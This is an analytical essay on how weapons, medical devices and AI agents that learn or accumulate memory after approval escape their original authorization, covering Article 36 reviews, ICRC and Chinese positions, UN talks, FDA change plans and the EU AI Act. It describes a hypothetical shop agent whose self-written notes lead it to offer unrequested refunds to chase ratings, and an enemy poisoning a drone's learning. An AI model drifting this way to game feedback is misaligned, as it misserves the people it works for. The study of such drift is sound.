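# Systems that change after authorization through learning or accumulated memory

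## What is authorized, and how a system can change afterwards

Before armed forces or companies use a new system, engineers generally test it, lawyers or managers review the results, and someone with the authority to do so approves it. This process suits a rifle or a payroll program, which will be much the same a year later. It suits some newer systems less well because they can change during use. A drone can retrain its image recogniser on footage from its own flights. An AI agent (a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code) can keep notes on past work and act on them. After some months, the system may behave differently from the one that passed the tests, although no one decided to change it.

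### What an authorization covers

Authorization here means the decision to let a system into service. For weapons, the groundwork includes a legal check called a weapons review. The main rule behind it is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the text in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. When a state that has joined the treaty studies, develops, buys or brings into service a new weapon or way of fighting, it must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

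Because of the words "some or all", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. The ICRC's 2006 guide to such reviews gives the example of a weapon whose very wide destructive radius makes it hard to use lawfully near civilians. It says the reviewer should attach conditions to the approval, and the armed forces should write them into the weapon's operating procedures or rules of engagement. Under the guide, a review examines the weapon's design together with its "normal or expected use", but a state need not foresee every possible misuse. An approval therefore covers a type of weapon, as tested, for the uses described to the reviewer.

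The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute and written by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, says American reviewers ask whether the design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned category. A weapon that passes all three tests may still come with restrictions on its use. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but a 2019 estimate cited in Buchan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, put the number of countries known to carry out reviews at fewer than 20. In much of the world, then, a weapon may never get an initial review, whether or not it changes later.

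Approving a weapon is separate from a commander's decision to use it on a particular day. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody can judge that two years beforehand. The reviewer can still help by turning test results into a checklist, which the commander compares with the day's conditions. Buchan gives the hypothetical example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather.

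This division of labour depends on the vehicle the commander sends out performing like the one the testers drove. If its recognition software has changed since the tests, the checklist's advice is based on an earlier version, and the commander may have no way of knowing.

Even the boundaries of an approved system can be unclear. In September 2026, a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) agreed to describe such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the new wording is looser. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, one sensor may spot the target today and a different one tomorrow, so it may not be possible to say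 in advance which combination makes up the weapon system. Approval of a launcher and its usual radar does not clearly cover other data sources that the launcher might later use.

### Frozen systems and learning in use

A trained model contains a large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as "truck". Training adjusts these numbers. In a frozen system, training stops before use, and the parameters stay fixed until people install a new version. Learning in use, which some writers call online or in situ learning, means that the system's behaviour keeps changing after deployment because of its own experience.

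A frozen system may still be poorly understood. Buchan points out that developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". But a frozen system's record at least comes from the same system that is deployed. A system that learns in use can acquire knowledge throughout its service life and use it in ways that no test covered, which further limits even thorough testing.

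Freezing, in this sense, means fixing a model's parameters. That fixed nearly everything about how an image recogniser behaved, but an AI agent can run on a completely frozen model and still behave differently from week to week because of what it has saved to memory.

### The parts of an agent that can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, sort the changeable parts of an agent into four: model, memory, tools and workflow.

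Changing the model means changing its parameters, usually through further training. Some systems create their own training tasks. In Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and trains on the results. SEAgent, which operates a computer, finds where its recent attempts failed and generates harder tasks around those points.

An agent's memory is the store of notes or records it keeps between tasks and reads when it acts. The AgentNet system saves its successful and failed attempts and retrieves the relevant ones when a new task arrives. The retrieved records change the text the model reads when it decides what to do, but the model's parameters stay the same.

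Tools are programs the agent can call, for instance to search a database or issue a payment. An agent may write a tool during one task and keep it for later ones, or it may fetch code written by strangers from a public site such as GitHub. The workflow is the order of steps and, where several agents cooperate, who does what. AFlow, a program that redesigns workflows automatically, represents each workflow as code, tests variants and uses the results to choose what to try next. Shao and colleagues found harmful drift, which they call misevolution, along all four routes.

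They write the whole process as one rule:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

In this notation, θ (theta) stands for the agent's four parts as they are now. The record of one task is τ (tau), which covers the situation at the start, what the agent did, the situation that followed, and so on to the end of the task. The feedback on that task is r, which may come from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The update procedure, f, takes the current parts, the record and the feedback, and returns θ′, the parts for the next task. It can change one part and leave the other three as they were.

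A system that applies the rule after every task changes according to θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), where i counts the tasks. The approver examined θ₀, the system before its first task, and a careful approver also examined f. But θ₁₀₀, the system after 100 tasks, also depends on 100 records and 100 pieces of feedback that did not exist at the time of approval. Two copies with the same θ₀ and f will therefore usually come to differ if they do different tasks, even though the same approval covers both.

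The designer of such an agent looks for the f that yields the highest total utility over all tasks, and Shao and colleagues note that utility is typically some function of performance. The formula does not keep safe behaviour constant while performance rises, so a designer who wants that has to build it in. The rule describes language-model agents, but it fits a learning weapon just as well, except that most of the change happens in the model's parameters.

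### Self-change, updates and changed surroundings

People often say that a system "has changed" when they mean different things. The system may have changed itself, which happens when f runs. People may have installed an update that replaced θ with a version they chose. Or θ may be unchanged while the system's environment has changed.

McKee and Colclough report a scenario from a May 2025 symposium on the law of war that contains two of these kinds of change. An enemy put tires on its tanks, and the other side's sensors stopped recognising the tanks as military targets. The weapon itself had not changed, so an inspector would have found its software identical to the approved version, but the approved test results would have been a poor guide to how it now performed. People then wrote a software update to deal with the tires. McKee and Colclough add that armies may need such updates within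 hours. If the recogniser had instead adjusted itself after a few bad sorties, that would have been the third kind of change.

These differences affect how each change can be checked. Somebody decides to install an update on a particular date, so a rule can require that person to get approval first. A system that changes itself has no such moment for approval unless somebody designs one in. Changed surroundings leave no trace in the software, so people can notice them only by watching the world or the system's results. All three can produce drift, a gradual or sudden departure from the behaviour that testers saw.

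Mixed cases are fairly common. For example, a drone may collect footage that engineers use to retrain it every month. One workable test is whether a person decided on that particular change before it took effect. By this test, monthly retraining is an update, although an engineer who installs the new version without testing it has made only a limited decision about how the system changes.

International drafting already treats self-change and human modification separately. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) provides that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Under another clause, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and engages targets, or the effects they expect from it. The draft does not define mission parameters,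 though they presumably include a mission's permitted area and duration. It is less clear whether they include a recogniser's internal numbers, which do not set the kind of target but do determine what the system identifies as one. The draft does not yet bind states. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a treaty conference in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument with no settled legal status.

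### A patrol drone and a customer-service agent

Two invented systems make the gap between θ₀ and θ₁₀₀ easier to see.

An army flies a patrol drone over a rural district to find and attack military vehicles. The approver saw a recogniser with a particular set of parameters, its scores on several thousand test images of farmland in daylight, the munition, and a short description of the update procedure. The approval allows attacks on military vehicles only, by day, away from buildings. After each sortie, analysts go through the footage and mark what the recogniser got right, got wrong or missed. Overnight a program adjusts the parameters to fit their marks, and the drone flies with the new ones in the morning without anyone approving them.

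A hundred sorties later, the airframe, the munition and the written conditions are the same, but the parameters have changed. The drone now finds trucks under camouflage netting that it used to miss, and its crews are pleased with it. It has also learned that covered vehicles parked along tree lines in this district have nearly always turned out to be military, so a cover and a row of trees now raise the score. Nobody knows whether it would attack a farmer's trailer under a tarpaulin, because the original test images contained hardly any such trailers and nobody has run the test again. A second drone of the same type, flying over the next valley under the same approval, has learned different associations.

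The customer-service agent works for an online shop. It runs on a frozen model from an outside supplier, has written instructions to refund faulty or missing goods, and can issue refunds of up to $50 through a payment tool. The manager who approved it read its answers to 300 scripted complaints and confirmed that the tool rejects larger refunds. The agent's notes file was empty at the time. Once deployed, the agent gets a star rating after each conversation, writes a note on what seemed to earn that rating, and reads the relevant notes before it answers the next customer.

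After 100 conversations, the model, the instructions and the payment tool are still as the manager left them, but the notes file has grown to about eighty entries. Several of them record that offering a refund early led to a five-star rating. When a customer asks where her parcel is, the agent offers her a refund. No refund exceeds the limit, and the ratings are excellent. This example is based on one in Shao and colleagues, in which a service agent learns to link refunds with positive feedback and starts offering them unasked.

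The shop's system is easier to inspect and correct than the army's, because nobody can read a recogniser's parameters the way the shop's manager could read the eighty notes. The manager could quickly read them all and delete the bad ones, but would first have to know that they are worth reading.

### The question and four answers to it

People who approved θ₀ may not have exercised control over θ₁₀₀. A common standard for weapons is meaningful human control, which requires people to understand a system well enough, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for its use of force. The GGE on LAWS draft instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under either wording, the drone's approver may no longer have any control over what the drone now classifies as a truck.

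One approach is to authorize only systems that do not learn in use, so that the system in the field stays as it was tested until someone replaces it. Another is to decide in advance what may change, how far, and by what tests, and let the system adapt within those limits. A third is to renew approval as the system changes, either on a schedule or whenever a change is large enough to matter, though lawyers disagree about when a modified weapon counts as a new one. The most permissive approach is to let systems adapt without central re-approval and rely on the people closest to them, because an enemy can use countermeasures as simple as old tires before headquarters approves a change.

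## The case for authorizing only systems that do not learn in use

An approval stays accurate as long as the system stays the same, so supporters of frozen systems want to require that systems not change while in use. Engineers can still collect footage from a frozen drone and train its successor on it, provided that the drones already flying stay as they are and someone approves the successor before it flies.

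This view rests on a claim about how much a reviewer can know in advance, so one can hold it without being hostile to machine learning.

### What a reviewer would have to foresee

Article 36 requires legal review before use, so the reviewer of a learning weapon has to judge behaviour that the weapon has not learned yet. For the patrol drone in the earlier example, the reviewer would first list everything that might cause an adjustment while it patrols that district, such as camouflage netting, smoke, decoys or an analyst's mistaken mark. For each item, they would predict how the overnight program would alter the parameters. They would then work out how the altered recogniser would treat everything else it might see, because an adjustment caused by netting may also change how it scores a tarpaulin. Finally, they would decide whether each resulting behaviour was lawful.

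Let R be the set of all versions that the update procedure f could produce from the approved version θ₀, and let L be the set of versions that an army could lawfully use in the approved circumstances. The approval holds for the future only if every member of R is also in L, or R ⊆ L. For a frozen system, R contains only θ₀, so testers have one version to check. For a learning system, R grows with the number of possible histories. Suppose each sortie could end in only two ways that matter for learning, far fewer than in reality. After 100 sorties there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible histories. Many would lead to practically the same drone, so this number overstates the work of testing. But testers could still try only a tiny fraction of the histories, and they would not know which ones mattered.

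An enemy can also influence what the drone learns. Suppose a hostile force realises that the drone learns from its own footage, and parks worn-out army trucks under tarpaulins all over the district. The analysts correctly mark each truck as military. The drone learns to treat tarpaulins as a sign of a target, and then it attacks farmers who use them. To predict these attacks, the reviewer would have had to foresee the enemy's trick.

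Review is even harder when the weapon selects its own targets, because the reviewer must also judge whether its software distinguishes military from civilian objects well enough. In the drone's case, learning alters that part of the software.

The argument has an exception for tightly constrained learning. For example, a gun might learn only how far to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, with the correction capped at a few degrees. A reviewer could test both extremes and a good sample of the settings between them. R is small and well mapped in this case, so the review could plausibly cover all of it. The argument is hard to answer for a recogniser that keeps relearning what a truck looks like, but it doesn't apply to every adjustable number in a weapon. Better methods for proving that R stays inside L would weaken it further.

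### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC (2021) makes a related argument from the law of war, but its objection is to unpredictability. Its position and background paper urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Customary law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike comes close to being unable to do so. According to the paper, a weapon's functioning may be opaque because machine learning is hard to interpret in general, and also because the functioning may change during use, for instance when learning shifts the targeting parameters over time.

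The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) likens the use of a weapon its user cannot understand to "blind firing". It says the concern grows when machine learning lets a weapon's functioning change after an attack has begun. After a paragraph on swarms, it concludes that "such machine learning-based" weapons would "likely be indiscriminate by nature". It is unclear whether "such" refers to every weapon that learns during an attack or only to the swarms. By March 2026 the ICRC had reissued the paper with a more cautious executive summary, which says that the loss of control "potentially" makes these weapons indiscriminate.

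In the ICRC's view, an attack starts at activation, and by then the commander must have judged every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. A recogniser that changes in flight undermines that judgement. The patrol drone changes overnight, so the version its commander activates each morning stays fixed until the drone lands. The ICRC's objection to change during an attack therefore does not apply to the drone, although the commander may understand that morning's version no better than one that changes in flight.

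The ICRC asks for a new legal review whenever learning between attacks changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, which would make little sense if it considered every learning weapon unlawful. Its proposed ban could also cover frozen weapons, because its examples of weapons likely to be unpredictable include those that "incorporate machine learning", with no exception for models that no longer change. An opaque frozen recogniser might fall under the ban, while the gun with the capped correction might not. Supporters of frozen systems can use much of the ICRC's reasoning, but they cannot cite the ICRC as calling for a ban on learning.

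Supporters of this restriction can also borrow the ICRC's argument about timing. The ICRC points out that states renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to use them, and that compliance was good. Anti-personnel mines, by contrast, were in wide use before the 1997 ban, and some military powers still refuse to give them up. If that pattern holds, states will find it easier to agree on a rule against learning in use before their armies depend on systems that do it.

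### China's five traits

China has put learning directly into its description of a weapon that states should ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
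- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: by interacting with its environment it learns on its own and expands its capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. The patrol drone's crew can call it back, and its recogniser can distinguish trucks from other things, though imperfectly. Either fact exempts the drone, whatever it has learned. Designers could exempt a far worse weapon by adding a working off switch.

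This ban covers only weapons that meet all five of its requirements, one of which is evolution. A weapon that evolves is therefore not banned unless it meets the other four, and a lethal, unstoppable and indiscriminate machine that learned nothing would fall outside the ban. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so such a machine would still be illegal, but then it is unclear what the new ban would add. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of target.

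The five traits in the 2022 paper also appear in one that China submitted in April 2018, as Kania (2018) found in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She noted that they exclude any weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down, and any weapon that has even limited human involvement and can tell legitimate targets from others. The Chinese military's dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), found that the threshold stayed the same through the 2025 talks. He argues that it excludes many systems China is developing.

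China wants to keep the definition narrow. It says that talks on practical controls depend on an agreed definition, and that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement because the underlying technology also has civilian uses. It also argues that autonomy at one stage of an attack, such as observation, need not cause indiscriminate harm, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology. For the weapons it calls acceptable, China proposes that people must always keep control of them and be able to suspend them at any time, and that their use must follow the basic rules on protecting civilians.

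This defence has some merit because a narrow ban that the major powers accept may restrain more weapons than a broad one that they ignore. But the two categories leave a gap for weapons that people can stop and whose learning has exceeded their makers' expectations. Such a weapon is not in the banned class, yet it seems unlikely to meet China's other condition that acceptable weapons be reliable and manageable. China invited more specific criteria for evolution, but until states agree on some, it will be unclear whose expectations count or how far a weapon must exceed them.

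### What the UN talks produced

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) came closer to a rule on learning. Its December 2025 draft would have stopped weapons from "significantly" modifying their own mission parameters without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1* records some concern about that word among participants in early 2026. The word would let a weapon make small changes on its own, and someone would have to decide when those changes had added up to a significant one.

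The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a few days later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the agreed measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". The ICRC's test is related, but it also requires that people be able to predict and explain the effects. His summary did not mention those requirements or learning.

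The clearest evidence on modification is a statement Türkiye made on the group's last day, hours before the adoption, which is recorded in a United Nations transcript. Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorized beforehand. So the near-final text apparently still had a provision on mission parameters, and at least one state read it permissively. On that reading, a drone could relearn what a truck looks like without breaching the rule, as long as its area, duration and class of target stayed the same. Türkiye also insisted that the text created no new legal obligations.

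Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

The Review Conference in November settled little more. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. According to Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group, Russia objected in the early hours of 21 November to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30. ABC News' *Nations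 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the softened agreement gives states until 2028 to work out a possible accord. A state that wants to authorize only weapons that do not learn in use will have to adopt that rule itself.

### Aviation's starting point

Civil aviation regulators have gone further than the diplomats, at least as a first step. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and left learning in operation for later work. In its AI safety roadmap from the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as different problems for safety assurance.

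Neither document is a binding rule. EASA began consulting in November 2025 on formal specifications that build on its guidance. Both regulators chose to address systems that do not learn in use first, and did not permanently rule out aircraft systems that do.

Authorizing only systems that do not learn in use fits the way aviation already operates. Regulators approve a particular design, manufacturers track every change to it, and when one aircraft shows a fault, engineers can look for the same fault in the others. Much of that benefit would disappear if each aircraft in a fleet had learned something different. But the comparison with weapons is imperfect. Enemies disguise targets to defeat a recogniser, while nobody disguises mountains and runways, so waiting for the next approved version does less harm to an airline than to an army.

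### Frozen systems that surprise people or fall behind

Critics correctly object that a frozen system can be as opaque as one that learns, which is why the ICRC's proposed ban could also cover frozen weapons.

Freezing a system preserves the value of its test results. If a recogniser makes no mistakes on n independent test images, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p. With 3,000 images, the limit is about one in a thousand. The figure holds only for conditions like those in the test images, so it doesn't cover tarpaulins if hardly any of the images showed one. It still applies to a frozen recogniser in flight. Once a learning recogniser has updated itself, the figure describes an earlier version, and testers would have to run the images again to get a new figure. After an accident, investigators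 can also reproduce a frozen system's mistake by showing it the same image.

Keeping an AI agent as it was when approved requires freezing more than its model. The online shop, for example, would also have to freeze its agent's tools and workflow, and either make the notes file read-only or wipe it after each conversation. The agent would then forget a returning customer's last complaint. That is a real loss for a shop, and many companies would probably rather accept some drift.

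The other objection is that a system that does not learn becomes outdated as conditions change. An outdated recogniser may miss disguised tanks, and it may also become more dangerous to civilians. If farmers in the district start buying surplus army trucks, more of the vehicles the drone takes for military targets will belong to civilians, even though its parameters are exactly as the reviewer approved them. A drone that learns in use might learn the difference from its analysts' marks.

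Supporters of frozen systems answer that people should then install a better version. The strength of this answer depends on how quickly they can train, test and approve one, and slow updates are a military disadvantage. Until the new version is ready, the commander has to restrict or ground the old one. The ICRC's reading of the law also supports this, since it regards activating a weapon against military vehicles as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. But the commander won't know the restriction is needed until someone finds out that farmers have been buying army trucks.

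## The case for approving the limits of change in advance

Supporters of limits set in advance want the approver to authorize a set of permitted changes together with the system, so that any later version inside the set already has approval. A commander who has grounded an outdated frozen drone would then get a replacement much sooner, because the approver would already have decided which replacements were acceptable.

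To approve open-ended learning for the patrol drone, a reviewer has to show that R, the set of versions the overnight program could produce, lies inside L, the set an army could lawfully use. If the reviewer approves limits instead, they choose a set of permitted versions, P, and show that P lies inside L. Each night the army checks whether the new version is in P. If it is, the drone flies with it in the morning, and if not, the drone keeps the old one. R can then be enormous, because nobody uses versions outside P.

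The reviewer no longer has to predict that an enemy will park old trucks under tarpaulins, or what the drone would learn from them. But someone must be able to tell whether a new version belongs to P, which nobody can do by reading a recogniser's parameters. In practice, P usually consists of the versions that pass certain tests, so this approach depends heavily on how good those tests are.

### Better means to the same goal

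*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) proposes a boundary between learning that optimises existing behaviour and learning that adds new behaviour. A weapon that optimises finds better ways to reach a fixed goal, such as a gun that learns how far to aim ahead of a moving vehicle.

A weapon could keep the same goal but pursue it more recklessly, so the article adds that the improvement must not increase the risk of behaviour that the law forbids. For example, a weapon may not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than its reviewers had expected, even if it might destroy more targets that way. Learning within this limit would not strictly need another legal review, but learning that increases the risk to civilians, or creates a new type of risk, counts as modification and would need one.

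Suppose the approved version of the drone recognises 700 of 1,000 test images of military trucks and wrongly flags 4 of 2,000 civilian vehicles. A month later it recognises 850 of the trucks, mainly because it has learned about camouflage netting, and still wrongly flags 4 civilian vehicles. The change is optimisation because the goal is the same and the tests show no added risk.

Then someone adds 300 images of farm trailers under tarpaulins. The approved version flags 3 of them and the new version flags 60. The goal still hasn't changed, but the risk to farmers has risen sharply, so the update counts as modification and the drone needs a new review. Without the extra images, the army would have classed the same update as optimisation.

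Reviewers therefore still need foresight, but of an easier kind. They have to list the things in the district that the drone must not attack, and people who live there could help. Collecting and labeling the test images is more work, although a computer can then run the test overnight. For testers to be 95% confident that the drone wrongly flags fewer than 1% of covered trailers, it has to classify about 300 images of them without a mistake. Testing forty kinds of civilian vehicle to the same standard would take about 12,000 images.

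This boundary is stricter than Türkiye's reading of the UN text on autonomous weapons, because it also depends on whether civilians are in more danger.

### Boothby's one-way rule

In his 2018 chapter *Dehumanization: Is There a Legal Problem Under Article 36?*, William Boothby, a weapons law scholar quoted in the 2023 article, accepted a weapon that learns to detect civilians and civilian objects more reliably. He rejected one whose learning lets it loosen constraints that reflect the law of targeting. For cases in between, he wanted testing to establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law.

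Under this rule, the patrol drone is allowed to learn that a tractor pulling a covered trailer is farm traffic, but it is not allowed to learn to attack vehicles parked beside houses, because its approval requires it to stay away from buildings. Learning about camouflage netting falls between these two cases, because it makes the drone attack things it used to leave alone.

A very literal version of the rule would be easy to automate. Let A(θ) be the set of test images that version θ would attack. The army accepts an update θ′ only if A(θ′) ⊆ A(θ₀), so the drone can drop targets but never add one. It could then never learn to find trucks under netting, and few armies would bother with learning on those terms. A more useful version applies only to C, the test images of civilian vehicles:

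A(θ′) ∩ C ⊆ A(θ₀) ∩ C

The drone may now add military targets, but it may not attack any civilian vehicle in the test that the approved version would have spared.

The formula is stricter than a cap on the total number of mistakes. Suppose an update stops the drone from flagging ten tractors but makes it flag two trailers. Civilians are safer overall, but the people with the trailers are in more danger. Boothby's phrase about more reliable detection could cover such an update, but the formula forbids it. An army might reasonably accept the tradeoff, but somebody should decide whether to accept it before the drone flies. Otherwise, the overnight program's updates will in effect settle the question.

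Boothby's demand that testers consider all possible outcomes is harder to meet. Taken literally, it again requires them to examine all of R. A nightly check avoids this by testing only the version the program has just produced, but it can miss anything the test images don't cover.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medicine has the most developed working example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make any change that fits the plan without applying again. Congress gave these plans a specific legal basis in December 2022.

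Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for a device that uses AI has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
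- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance, which is the current one, has the same three parts.

The agency wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on more data of the same kind or adding support for another camera that meets set specifications can qualify. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may need a new authorization, and selling the changed device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction.

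In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the software's plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. One retrained version can also predict instability before it begins. Doctors would presumably welcome that, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs new authorization before it can offer the feature. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but needs new authorization because it checked the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

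Comparing each update with the original device prevents small losses from adding up to a large one. If a manufacturer instead compared each update with the one before and allowed a loss of one percentage point, performance could fall twenty points over twenty updates without any update failing a test. Comparison with the original limits the total loss to one point, however many updates there are. The drone's nightly check should also use the original version as its baseline.

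In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for devices that update themselves. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries or guardrails for the automatic changes and discuss them with the agency early. The plan should also give the expected frequency of updates and explain whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. If devices in different hospitals may learn different things, the manufacturer should describe the local conditions that justify this. The FDA also asks about plans for rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. An army that wrote such a plan would have to account for its two drones in neighbouring valleys learning different associations.

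The more often a system updates, the more likely it is that at least one bad update will pass its tests. Suppose one nightly update in ten is unacceptable, and the tests wrongly pass 5% of unacceptable updates. Over 100 nights the program will produce about ten bad updates. If the test errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests that would be too weak for the drone can therefore be adequate for a manufacturer that updates once a year.

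So far few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, and that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers called this a missed opportunity and said that the barriers to using the plans were still unidentified. They also found that 72% of the plans reported all four elements they looked for, which were a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

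The developers of Fibresolve, a device for diagnosing a lung disease, updated it under a plan of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). The developers also had to check that the update was not worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. But Fibresolve is a locked device, and its developers retrained and tested it before they released the update. It is good evidence that plans can work for updates of that sort, and much weaker evidence that they can work for a system that retrains itself every night.

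### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union has put a similar idea into its AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements on accuracy, logging, human oversight and other matters. Three provisions bear on systems that change later:

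- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.
- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.
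- Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must mitigate any loops that remain.

A hiring tool can easily create such a loop. If it rejects a certain kind of applicant, the company never sees those applicants do well in the job, and the next round of training seems to confirm that the tool was right.

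*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) comes from CERRE, a regulation think tank whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The paper uses the example of a retailer's hiring tool. The personnel department regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. The original approval can stand if the provider anticipated and assessed such shifts and they stay within the limits of its risk assessment. Otherwise, the retraining may be a substantial modification. CERRE notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment.

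A provider has an obvious reason to describe the permitted changes broadly, because a broad description avoids later assessments. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how much detail the description needs. A provider presumably could not write that its hiring tool may change in any way that improves hiring, since the exemption covers only changes determined beforehand, but it is unclear how much more specific it would have to be. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The FDA's preference for a few specific, testable changes seems a better approach, because someone who grants a very broad approval knows little about what will happen.

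Even a precise limit on one system can miss harm that appears in another. In a second CERRE example, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another factors that estimate into its threshold for sounding an alarm on the ward. The risk system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

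Providers have some time to work this out. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws. Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded* adds that systems on the market before the rules apply to them stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but that "significantly" still has to be defined. Depending on that definition, a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and retrains itself monthly might keep its exemption for years or lose it quickly.

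These rules will not apply to the patrol drone, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments keep this exclusion. An army can still adopt the method voluntarily.

### Whether an agent with open-ended memory can comply

The online shop's agent will probably avoid the high-risk rules too, because it plays no part in credit or insurance decisions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats customer-service agents as high-risk when they become part of such decisions. But if the retailer replaced its hiring tool with an agent that keeps notes on which candidates turned out well, that agent would be high-risk.

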